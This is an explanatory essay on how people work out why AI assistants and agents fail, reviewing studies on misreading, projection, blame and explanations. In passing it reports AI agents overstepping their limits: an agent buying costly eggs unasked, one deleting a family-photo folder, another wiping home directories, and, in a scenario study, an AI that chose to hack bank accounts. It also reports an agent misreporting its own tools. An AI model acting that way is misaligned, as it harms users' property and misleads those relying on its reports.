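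Participants also had trouble remembering failures. When Mittal and colleagues asked them at the start to describe a time when an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure that fit the study's definition. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Interviews that begin by asking people to recall a failure probably collect an unrepresentative sample of failures.

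The study can't show whether people can tell a misunderstanding from an inability to do the task, because the researchers excluded failures caused only by limited capability. They did include cases where an agent is wrong about its own tools. One Reddit user reported that an agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. Participants rated this category as one of the least serious, with an average of 1.8 out of 5. But they knew from the scenario that the agent was wrong, and a user who believes the agent wouldn't know that.

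The longer an agent works between messages, the fewer chances its user has to notice an error. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 types of failure, including errors that nobody noticed before they affected later steps or other people. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, but it bought a dozen for about $31, and the charge made the misreading hard to miss. A user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent from Anthropic, to clean up a desktop couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

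As with the home directories that GPT-5.6 wiped, the user can't tell from the loss alone whether the AI misread the request or made a mistake carrying it out. A list of the deleted files, with the reason for each deletion, might have helped the user tell, and a list of the files to be deleted, shown beforehand, might have saved the photographs. Wang and colleagues found failures of visibility at both low and high levels of autonomy, but they warn that their counts can't be used to estimate how common these failures are. The databases rely on public reports, so they contain only failures that somebody eventually noticed.

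## Which wrong explanations people favour, and when

People who notice a failure but explain it wrongly may err at random, or they may share a bias, meaning they tend to err in the same direction. In the invented table used earlier to explain scoring, people mistook misreadings for inabilities far more often than the reverse. Random errors would have gone both ways about equally often, so the imbalance is a bias. Asking more people averages out random errors but not a shared bias, which remains in any labels pooled from their answers.

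A bias in this sense can be rational. Someone who has spent years with an assistant that could do very little will reasonably suspect that a better one failed because it couldn't do the task, and will often be wrong. The bias then comes from beliefs that were true of the old assistant, so better reasoning alone wouldn't remove it.

Few of the relevant experiments ask people to choose between saying that an AI misunderstood the request and saying that it could not do the task. Most measure blame, trust or expected performance, so we have to infer which wrong explanation people would favour.

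### Blaming the machine or oneself

Self-serving bias is the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on someone or something else. A user with this bias would blame the assistant for buying the wrong ticket and overlook that they had left out the state. In a confusion matrix, failures caused by underspecified requests would appear as misreadings or inabilities.

Serenko (2007), in *Are interface agents scapegoats?*, tested whether users credit themselves with successes and blame software agents for failures. The 202 participants used Microsoft Office, which had agents that offered help, and they did not always show this bias. Serenko and Cocosila had reached the same conclusion in a preliminary study, *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*. These findings don't rule out a bias that appears in some people or some situations.

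Gurney (2023) found something closer to a self-serving pattern. Users who got worse outcomes with an agent rated it as less able, less benevolent and lower in integrity than users who got better outcomes with the same agent, even though the users' own behaviour caused the difference in outcomes. However, they were rating the agent's character, not explaining what went wrong.

Other users blame themselves instead. People interviewed about voice assistants tended to do this when a request had been ambiguous, and one person whose web agent had frozen suspected their own ignorance. The voice assistant users may well have been right, but the person with the frozen agent was probably wrong, since a website may have been blocking it. To show that self-blame is a bias, a study would need to include both failures that users caused and failures they didn't, and find that people blamed themselves too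 often across the two.

Neither tendency does much to explain how users choose between misreading and inability, because both causes lie in the machine. A user who blames the assistant still has to decide whether it misunderstood the request or could not do the task.

### When the machine acts on its own

Serenko also found that the more autonomous the Office agents were, the more users blamed them for failure and credited them for success. The autonomy was modest by current standards. It included, for example, giving advice in real time instead of waiting in a help menu. Because credit rose along with blame, users seem to have held the agent responsible for whatever it did on its own, and probably weren't just looking for a scapegoat.

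Robotics researchers were asking a similar question at about the same time. *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006) examined a robot's autonomy and transparency. According to NC State, participants in a later experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it.

People may be right to blame a robot more when it is more autonomous, because an error is more likely to have started with a robot that chose its own actions than with the person watching it. This is a bias only if people also blame the robot more when it is merely described as more autonomous and the true cause of the error is the same.

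Autonomy's effect on whether people attribute a failure to misreading or inability is harder to predict. An agent that picks its own steps has more chances to head for the wrong goal, but it also meets more obstacles it can't get past.

### Judging machines by what people find hard

Language models have passed business school exams but failed to count the letters in a word, which people who can pass such exams can almost always do. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people expect an AI to struggle where humans struggle, a habit they call human projection.

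Researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5, now long out of date, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and its accuracy was unrelated to how difficult they were for people. Then 911 people each tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen human.

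People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Their estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 0.32 points for each extra percentage point of difficulty, roughly half the drop for humans (0.66). They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

Participants also revised their expectations of ChatGPT after seeing it succeed or fail on another problem. Failing an easy problem lowered their expectations more than failing a hard one, as it would for a person, but the effect was small. The regression estimate implies a gap of about five percentage points between the easy and hard failures in the experiment. After successes, expectations were about 13 points higher when the problem was hard than when it was easy.

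Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, because users know little about how an AI works or what its training covered, and human performance is a natural place to start. Projection would help users predict a model that did fail more often on tasks people find harder. A general belief that machines are good at mathematics may also partly explain why estimates fell less steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT than for humans. The 10% of participants most optimistic about humans made estimates that fell about as gently with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT.

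Making the AI seem human appears to strengthen projection. In another experiment, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or a human, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. When the AI was called Morgan and had a human-like logo, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for everything. When it was presented as a "black box", 15% did, and more people found the best policy (73%, against 55%). In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer also chose the AI for everything when it was presented as a black box, but no more of them found the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems humans found hard.

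### Whether easy failures put people off

If people judge AI by human standards, silly errors should put them off more than understandable ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, using 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written prompts. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

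Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a $0.50 reward if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them. For someone indifferent to risk, that is $0.50 times the probability of success, so a bid of $0.25 implies that they expect a 50% chance of success.

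| Failures seen in ten attempts | Mean bid |
|---|---|
| One | $0.27 |
| Three | $0.24 |
| Five | $0.21 |

People bid less after more failures, as expected. But those who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid almost as much ($0.23) as those who had seen it fail on hard ones ($0.25), and the difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had decided beforehand that a five-cent difference would be meaningful, and their estimate is precise enough to make a difference that large unlikely.

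This counts against the idea that easy failures are especially damaging, but it doesn't refute projection. On a separate questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, the people who saw easy failures did become more pessimistic than the others. Participants also had a good chance to learn the pattern, because the examples ran in order of difficulty. Someone who learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could sensibly have bid less on those and more on complex ones, leaving the average bid about the same.

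In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people generalise from a single answer. They collected 18,972 cases in which someone estimated whether a language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. A small language model trained on these responses predicted that people would revise their estimates after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones.

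People seem to generalise more from a model's failures than from its successes. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change their expectations about a question on metabolism. This makes sense if they thought the model lacked the scientific knowledge. If they thought it had misread the chemistry question, they would have less reason to doubt it on metabolism. But Vafa and colleagues did not ask people what they thought had gone wrong, and someone who believed the model was generally careless with questions might also have lowered their expectations for both subjects.

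People could still end up too confident. When Vafa and colleagues simulated users who would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure of its answer, predictions about GPT-4 scored worse than those about much smaller models (0.379, against 0.392 for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca). With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored best. All these models are old, and the gap at the 99% threshold is small.

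### From human-like expectations to the wrong cause

People who project human abilities onto an AI could mistake an inability for a misunderstanding. Suppose a user asks an assistant how many times the letter r appears in a word, and the answer is wrong. Any adult could do this, and the assistant has just written a fluent letter for the same user, so the user thinks it can probably count letters and concludes that it misunderstood the question. The user rewords the question several times, but this doesn't help.

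Dreyfuss and Raux's model of projection makes it possible to put numbers on this. In their model, the difficulty that a person perceives is a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × AI difficulty,

where *λ* runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). The rest of the calculation goes beyond their paper, and its numbers are invented. Treat difficulty, *d*, as the chance that the assistant can't do the task, and let *m* be the chance that it misreads a request. If the two are independent, and cases with both faults are set aside, then

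P(misreading | failure) = *m*(1 − *d*) / [*m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)*d*].

Suppose an assistant misreads one request in ten, and that 5% of people fail at counting letters while the assistant fails 80% of the time. After a wrong answer, a user who projects fully, assuming the assistant finds the task as easy as people do (*d* = 0.05), would put the probability of a misreading at 68%. With the assistant's true failure rate (*d* = 0.8), the probability is 3%. A user halfway between the two (*λ* = 0.5) would estimate 13%, so in this example only strong projection makes misreading seem the more likely cause.

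The same habit produces the opposite error on tasks that people find hard. For example, a user might ask an assistant to translate a page into a language that 90% of people can't write but that gives the assistant trouble only 5% of the time. Suppose the assistant translates the wrong page. If the user fully projects human difficulty onto the assistant, they will put the chance that it misread the request at 1%, when the correct figure is 68%. They will then conclude that the language was too hard for the assistant, and won't think to specify the page more clearly.

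None of these experiments tested whether expecting an AI to be human-like leads people to name the wrong cause when it fails. Dreyfuss and Raux asked people whether the AI would succeed, Vafa and colleagues asked whether it would succeed on a second question, and the diagram experiment measured bids. Shome and colleagues found that what agents could do did not match novices' mental models of them. This gives some indirect support to the idea that people have human-like expectations of AI, but it doesn't show which cause the novices would name.

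Before each bid, Anthis and colleagues asked participants how difficult the task seemed. Two of the possible answers were that the tool could do it but the participant couldn't "figure out the prompt", and that the tool couldn't do it "with any prompt". A study of how people explain failures would need nearly the same options, but these participants were predicting how a new task would go. Anthis and colleagues suggest separating the two perceptions in future work.

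Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that fails by misunderstanding the question, not by being unable to answer it. The chatbot, Dewey, answers parents' questions by matching them to prepared answers. When it matches badly, the parent gets sound advice on a different question. The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. For some parents the useless answers were understandable, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. For others they were strange, such as recommending baby food brands.

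Raters had judged the two sets of answers equally useless, but the strange answers lowered parents' belief in Dewey's general performance by 80% more. Dewey was highly accurate overall, yet only 39% of parents who saw the strange answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the other set.

The parents estimated how often Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. A chatbot that misunderstands questions will answer fewer of them correctly, so these estimates don't show that parents mistook a misreading for an inability. For a system that only selects from prepared answers, understanding the question is most of the skill. The experiment does show that people draw different conclusions from misunderstandings depending on how human the misunderstandings seem.

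### Blame is a different question

"It was the AI's fault" doesn't explain a failure, because it fits a misreading and an inability equally well. A diagnosis is a claim about what happened inside the system, so a rerun or a log can prove it wrong, but no rerun can settle who deserves criticism. If the woman who wanted Portland, Oregon, never mentioned the state, the diagnosis is an underspecified request, though she might still blame the developer for building an assistant that spends money without asking.

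Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online studies in which people in Britain and the United States read about an AI that hacked bank accounts after a conversation with a user. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, the user asked it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI chose the method itself. Participants rated separately, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the loss and how much each was to blame. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

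| | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **User ordered the hacking** | | |
| Caused the loss | 82 | 62 |
| To blame | 87 | 47 |
| Likelihood of the loss without this party | 24 | 22 |
| **User asked only for money** | | |
| Caused the loss | 51 | 80 |
| To blame | 50 | 74 |
| Likelihood of the loss without this party | 41 | 19 |

When the user ordered the hacking, participants blamed him far more than the AI, even though they thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely if either he or the AI had not been involved. Of the three questions, the one about likelihood is closest to a diagnosis, because it is about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Someone who saw only the blame ratings would wrongly conclude that participants thought the AI had made little difference.

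The ratings of cause lie between the other two, which suggests that moral judgment also affects them. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the order and a human did the hacking. The human was rated 40 points higher on blame than the AI had been for carrying out the same kind of order (87 against 47), and 22 points higher on cause (84 against 62). People apparently assume that a person could have refused.

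Ratings of responsibility also depend on who else is in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had failed to test the AI's security risks, participants rated the user as less responsible, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. People may therefore rate the user differently depending on whether a survey mentions the developer, even if the failure is identical.

The last study is the most relevant to misreading. It divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the language model (78 against 69) and blamed it more (79 against 70), even though the language model had turned an innocent request into a plan to rob a bank. If people generally give more weight to the part that acts than to the part that interprets,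 they may wrongly attribute a misreading to the part that acts. That would fit the viewers who reported physical difficulty when a robot arm had handled the wrong object. The evidence is thin, because the gap was about nine points and was not significant when the user had ordered the hacking.

Participants in all five studies were told who had done what, so the results show how people assign responsibility once they know the facts, but not whether they would have worked out those facts themselves. A bank robbery is also an unusually serious failure, and most people are less likely to think in terms of guilt when an assistant plays the wrong song.

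### What experience and training change

People who follow AI closely may project less. In the diagram experiment, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. Those who read or watched more showed no significant difference. After five easy failures, the first group bid about nine cents less than the others, a large gap given an average bid of around 24 cents. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, and it held after correcting for multiple comparisons. People who read about AI may differ from those who don't in other ways, and reading about AI is different from using it. Most of the novices in Shome and colleagues' study used chatbots often, and many still didn't realise that their web agent had got stuck.

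Technical training can introduce errors of its own. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, showed people with and without a background in AI three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to deliver food. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its actions, another only described them, and the third displayed the numbers it used to choose them. Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, for different reasons, and the people with an AI background were more prone to do so. Every robot completed its task, so the experiment tested impressions of competence, not explanations of failure. But it gives some reason to doubt that technical training only removes mistakes from people's explanations.

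People's known biases do not all favour the same wrong explanation. Beginning programmers often thought the model needed more technical words, when their descriptions mostly lacked information. They tended to assume the model had misread them, whereas the robot viewers tended to assume a physical failure. Self-serving bias and self-blame have opposite effects on whether users think they were at fault, and the effect of projection should change direction with the difficulty of the task.

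An experiment could test this last prediction by showing the same people failures caused by misreading and failures caused by inability, with both kinds drawn from tasks that humans find easy and tasks that humans find hard. If projection drives people's explanations, they will name misreading too often on the easy tasks and inability too often on the hard ones. If they instead tend to doubt machines' skill, they will name inability too often on both.

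## What helps people find the right cause

To tell whether an AI misunderstood them or could not do the task, users need to know what it was trying to do and, if that was the right thing, why it stopped. Many failures reveal neither. A robot that gets stuck on its first movement hasn't shown its goal, and a voice assistant's stock apology could mean either that it misunderstood or that it could not do the task. Researchers have tested whether people judge the cause better when given the missing information, first with robots and more recently with language models.

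### A robot that shows what it is attempting

Suppose a robot grips a cup that is too heavy for it. Its hand doesn't move, so an onlooker can't be sure if it is trying to lift, push or pull the cup. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had the robot act out the rest of the task with other parts of its body. If it is trying to lift the cup, its hand stays on the cup while its elbow rises the way the hand would have.

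A program generates this motion for each task. The difference between where the hand is stuck and where it should have gone gives an intended movement, *u*. The program looks for a smooth motion that keeps the hand still, avoids collisions and makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ |*v*| |*u*| (cos *θ*)³

The sum runs over the elbow, shoulder and base. For each, *v* is its movement and *θ* is the angle between that movement and *u*. Large movements in the intended direction therefore score best. An elbow movement at 60 degrees to the intended direction scores an eighth of what the same movement would score in the intended direction, since cos 60° is a half. The robot makes the attempt quickly, returns more slowly and does this three times.

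Simpler methods worked less well. When the program copied how the robot's joints would have turned in a successful lift, the elbow went down, which did not look like lifting.

Kwon and colleagues tested the motion with 120 Americans recruited online. Each watched a simulated robot fail at one of five impossible tasks, such as lifting the cup, opening a locked cabinet or pushing a shelf that would not move. Half saw the new motion, and the other half saw the best existing automatic method, in which the robot backs away from the point of failure and returns to it three times. Viewers then ranked four possible goals. Of those who saw the repeated failure, 60% ranked the right goal first, compared with 95% of those who saw the new motion. The gain was largest for pushing, because a robot that reaches for a cup already looks as if it is trying to lift it.

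The viewers also ranked five possible causes. The true cause (for example, that the cup was too heavy) had an average rank of 3.02 after the repeated failure and 1.98 after the attempt. Random ranking would give an average of 3, so people seem to have learned almost nothing from the repeated failure about why the robot had stopped. The 1.98 probably understates how well the group that saw the attempt did, because Kwon and colleagues also accepted another of the five options as correct, that the robot was not strong enough. Someone who ranked that first and the heavy cup second had made no error.

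None of the five causes was a misreading. The wrong options were a breakdown, not knowing how to do the task and waiting for permission. The viewers also hadn't asked the robot for anything, so they had no request to compare with its goal. The result on goals still matters for misreading, because someone who asked for the cup to be lifted and can see the robot straining to lift it can rule out a misreading.

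The method works only when something blocks the robot's hand. It can't show that the robot failed to see or grip an object, and poor vision is one of the faults people could most easily mistake for a misunderstanding.

### Restatements, plans and questions

A language model can put its goal into words. *OnGoal* (2025) describes a chat interface that tracks each of the user's goals and shows how the model interpreted it. The display flagged goals the model had misinterpreted or overlooked, and users adjusted their prompts accordingly. When the model seemed stuck, people with an ordinary chat window often repeated similar prompts with little success.

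Restating a user's request helps only if the restatement adds detail the user left out. Suppose a woman wants to fly to Portland, Oregon, but the assistant assumes she means Portland, Maine. "You want a Friday morning flight to Portland" wouldn't reveal the error, because the assistant would write the same sentence for either city. "You want a Friday morning flight to Portland, Maine" would reveal it before it cost her anything.

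A plan contains more detail than a restatement, but people may not read the detail critically. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a now long-outdated model. The assistant wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. On average, those who could not edit the plans trusted flawed and correct ones at about the same rate, 87%. Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgment, and some made correct plans worse.

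In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step. It therefore left one transaction out, and every run with the unedited plan failed. A reader of the plan would rightly conclude that the agent had identified both transactions. To foresee the failure, they would have had to remember the one-action limit from the tutorial.

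The agent correctly planned a trip to Japan, but then tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. It succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases when it ran alone and 22% to 23% when users could step in. A plan is therefore fairly good evidence of the agent's goal when it made the plan, but poor evidence of whether it can reach that goal or will stick to it.

Clarifying questions can rule out one cause of an error. If an assistant asks "Oregon or Maine?" and the user answers, an underspecified request can't explain a later ticket to the wrong city. But being asked also changes how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received one good answer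 and two that broke a stated requirement.

People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also spent less time reading (an average of 55 seconds versus 81) and felt that the assistant understood their requirements better. They named the planted error less often (in 30% of cases versus 38%), though that difference could be due to chance.

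The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. In the lock example, the user needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to fit it themselves and followed their answer, but recommended an arrangement that took two weeks. Among people who had been asked questions, 60% accepted an answer with an error like this, compared with 43% when the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled once the assistant has asked about it. Those parts may also have been more convincing because they fit people's preferences better, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

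All the answers were prepared in advance, so the questions could not prevent errors as they could in ordinary use. A user who feels understood may misdiagnose a failure because they don't consider that the AI misread their request. If the lock arrives late, they may assume that nobody could have delivered it sooner, even though the supporting sources in the experiment included options that met the deadline.

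### Saying why it stopped

When an AI has the right goal but fails, the user still has to find out why. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested how much a robot needs to say about a failure. Their simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, including an object hidden behind another, an object out of reach and a faulty motor controller.

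Each participant first diagnosed six failures without help. They then diagnosed twelve more under one of five conditions. Some people still got no explanation. The others read a sentence like one of these:

| What the explanation contained | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because the object is hidden from view |
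| Failed action and recent history | It finished scanning its current location but could not find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object because the object is hidden from view |

People diagnosed the robot's failures better when an explanation included context than when they got no explanation or one that only named the failed action. Recent history also helped, and explanations that combined the failed action, context and recent history helped most. These combined explanations helped even with faults inside the robot, which weren't visible in the pictures of the scene.

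This is less surprising than it sounds, because the context clause more or less states the answer, for example that the object is hidden from view. The experiment mainly shows that people can understand and use a true explanation in plain words, and that "could not find the object" is too little information. In an earlier version with 45 people, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) found that naming the failed action made people more confident about which action had failed, but that adding the reason led them to significantly better repairs.

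The 2021 results come from 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each condition. The researchers recruited 80 but excluded ten who diagnosed all six of the first failures correctly, assuming they weren't novices. The comparison between conditions is still fair, because everyone took the first test before seeing any explanation. But one in eight recruits needed no help, so the remaining sample may overstate how much help the public needs. Das and colleagues also assumed that the robot's plan was sound, so again no failure came from the robot misunderstanding an instruction.

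Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, collected 32 failed runs of a coding agent built on GPT-4. In nine, the agent had misunderstood the problem's requirements, and in 18 it had run out of permitted attempts without making progress. Ten people in non-technical jobs, such as product managers and designers, tried to identify the root causes of three failures each. Their average accuracy was 18% with the raw log, 52% when a chatbot of their choice had also explained the log, and 76% with a structured report that included a diagram of the run and suggested repairs.

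The gap is large, but the study had only ten participants. Each person judged one failure per condition, so marking answers simply right or wrong would produce only multiples of 10%. The reported scores aren't, so they must include partial credit, but the paper doesn't describe how it worked. Joshi also gives no breakdown by cause, so we can't tell whether the report helped people recognise misunderstandings or only helped them see that the agent had run out of attempts.

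Commercial products rarely show users a report like that, but they can at least word their error messages well. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of design advice for AI products, recommends that messages describe the system's limits as specifically as possible. In its example, a running app should tell the user to add three songs so that it can make a playlist, instead of just announcing that there are no playlists. That message attributes the problem to missing information, while a message that there isn't enough data to predict next year's fares to Paris attributes it to the system and saves the user from rewording the question. The chapter doesn't test what users conclude from such messages. A stated limit is also only as reliable as the system's knowledge of itself, and agents sometimes report that they lack a tool they have.

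### A fixed set of questions

People can also do better with the same evidence if they examine it in a set order. The US Army developed the after-action review, in which a team reviews what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues adapted it for people who assess AI systems in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022). All 65 participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours, but none had taken a class in AI or machine learning.

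The participants watched an AI lose a simplified version of the game StarCraft II and looked for problems in its reasoning. Everyone saw the same diagram of the moves the AI had considered and the results it had predicted. The diagram contained ten bugs. In one, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two soldiers of a certain type on the next turn, although the opponent had only one building that could produce them and it could make only one per turn.

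One group worked through the diagram freely, while the review group had to finish one row before starting another. For every problem they marked, they said what was wrong, why it had happened and what they would change, and they could also label it.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision of the reports | 18% | 12% |

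The review group's odds of finding any given bug were about six times as high. Precision rose along with recall, so they didn't find more bugs just by reporting everything. Several reports of the same bug counted as one success, so 18% precision doesn't mean that the other 82% of reports were all false alarms. The group still missed more than three quarters of the bugs, even though the researchers had exaggerated some bugs after people in a pilot study failed to spot them.

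The review group also took longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the extra time or the row-by-row order. People whose labels named a concept, such as "bad prediction", tended to do better than people who used numbers, though the better participants may have written better labels.

Participants knew the AI was playing to win, so they practised finding faulty reasoning and had no misunderstood requests to find. The routine should carry over to failed requests fairly easily, because asking "what was supposed to happen?" makes users state the full request before blaming anyone, which may reveal a missing detail.

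### Explanations that are wrong

All these aids work by getting people to believe what the system tells them. If a robot reports a hidden object when its motors are at fault, its owner will try to fix the wrong problem. In a further experiment with 41 people, Das and colleagues replaced their hand-written sentences with ones from a trained model and found no significant difference in how well people diagnosed failures. But the ten versions of the model they trained produced exactly the right sentence only 82% of the time on average.

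People seem to be bad at noticing when a fluent explanation is wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged a model's answers without being able to check them. Showing the model's reasoning, or an explanation it wrote afterwards, made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was correct. The only format that helped them tell right answers from wrong ones gave arguments both for and against the answer. A user whose request failed could similarly ask for the best case that the AI misread the request and the best case that it lacked the ability, though whether this would help people find the right cause is an open question.

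Explanations can also raise confidence without improving understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read the model's explanations of its earlier answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%. Someone who understood why the model gave its earlier answers should have been able to predict the later ones more accurately.

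Readers can misjudge which of a model's intermediate steps mattered, even though these steps look like a more direct record of what the model did. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested this by removing steps and counting an earlier step as influential if a later one changed without it. The study then gave 80 people 50 questions in which they had to pick the influential step from four candidates, and found that people misread how the steps were connected. So a user who reads "the user probably means Maine" in a model's reasoning has a useful clue about the booking, but not proof that this sentence led to it.

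Plausibility is also a poor guide on hard problems. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so this result won't hold in general, but it does describe the situation of someone who asks an AI for help because they don't know the answer.

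### A procedure for users

An AI's account of its own failure is weak evidence, so a user is better off changing something and seeing what happens. The suggested steps below adapt the researchers' reruns for a single user with a chat window. None of the experiments described here tested them as a sequence.

Suppose the treasurer of a choir uploads its payment records and asks an assistant, "List the members who haven't paid this year." The list includes several people who she knows have paid. The task changes nothing in her files, so she can safely repeat it. (For a purchase or a deletion, she should ask the assistant to describe what it would do, and not let it act.)

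1. Ask for a restatement. She starts a new conversation with the same file and request, and asks the assistant to say first which dates it will use. It answers that it will look for payments since 1 January, but the choir's year begins in September. The assistant has the wrong goal, so she suspects a misreading or an underspecified request. If it had given the right dates and still produced a wrong list, inability or a slip would be more likely. This step can deceive her because the question may prompt the assistant to think about dates that it ignored the first time. It is also best to ask before complaining, since an assistant that has heard the complaint may just agree with it.

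2. Supply the missing fact. She adds that the year runs from September to August, and the new list is correct. The assistant could evidently do the task. She then checks whether it already had the dates. If the spreadsheet's heading gave them, the assistant misread her. In fact nothing in the file or the conversation did, so her request was underspecified. Had the list still been wrong, she might have suspected inability, but a second missing fact could have the same effect, for example that couples pay under one name.

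3. Rerun the request unchanged. One success could be luck, so she runs the original request five times and the expanded one five times, each in a new conversation with the assistant's memory switched off. The original fails every time and the expanded one always works. If the added fact made no difference, the chance that all five successes would land on the five expanded requests is 1 in 252. A mixture of successes and failures on the original would have pointed to an unreliable assistant. Consistent failure, though, fits a misreading as well as an inability. She could also reword the original without adding any facts, because *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that models often respond to superficial differences in phrasing. If rewording alone fixed the list, the missing dates would be a less convincing explanation.

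4. Try an easier version. This is mainly for cases where the added fact doesn't help. She could paste in ten members' records and ask the same question with the dates included. If the assistant gets these right but fails on all 300, it probably understands the question and can't cope with the size or format of the file. The small sample may have left out the awkward cases, however, such as the couples. And a task that looks easier to her isn't necessarily easier for the assistant, as the mathematics problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment showed.

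5. Try another system. She replaces the members' names with numbers, for privacy, and gives the original request to a different assistant. If that one succeeds, the task is possible, but she still doesn't know whether the first assistant misread her or lacked the skill. Comparing what the two did may tell her. *AgentFixer* (2026) describes a request about a question posted on Amazon, which a system using a Mistral model failed and one using GPT-4o completed. An automated tool that examined only the failed run blamed a component that had produced no output. When a tool compared the two runs, it found that the failed system had misidentified the task. If both assistants fail the treasurer in the same way, her request may lack something, or they may share a weakness. The second assistant could also succeed by guessing that a choir's year starts in September, and she would then wrongly conclude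 that her request had been clear.

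## Whether people's explanations can be used to train an AI

A developer might want to collect thousands of explanations like the choir treasurer's and use them to train a model. That only makes sense if the explanations are right often enough and add information to the feedback users already give.

### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose again that the assistant bought a ticket to Portland, Maine, for the woman who had mentioned her firm's Oregon office. She could tell the developer four things.

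| Kind of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| A rating | Thumbs down |
| A correction | "I wanted Portland, Oregon" |
| What was wrong | "The destination is wrong" |
| Why it went wrong | "It ignored what I said about the Oregon office" |

Only the last is an attribution. People often confuse the last two, but "the destination is wrong" describes the ticket, and it would be just as true if the assistant had understood the request and clicked the wrong menu item.

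Ratings are the simplest kind of feedback to use in training. The developer raises the probability of responses that users liked and lowers the probability of those they disliked. But a thumbs down doesn't show whether the problem was the city, the price or the time of day.

A correction gives the model something to aim at. The developer can generate the right booking and train the model to imitate it, or train the model to prefer it to the failed one. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to do without the new response. They show the model the user's next message together with the original request, and check how this changes the probability of each token in the response it had already given:

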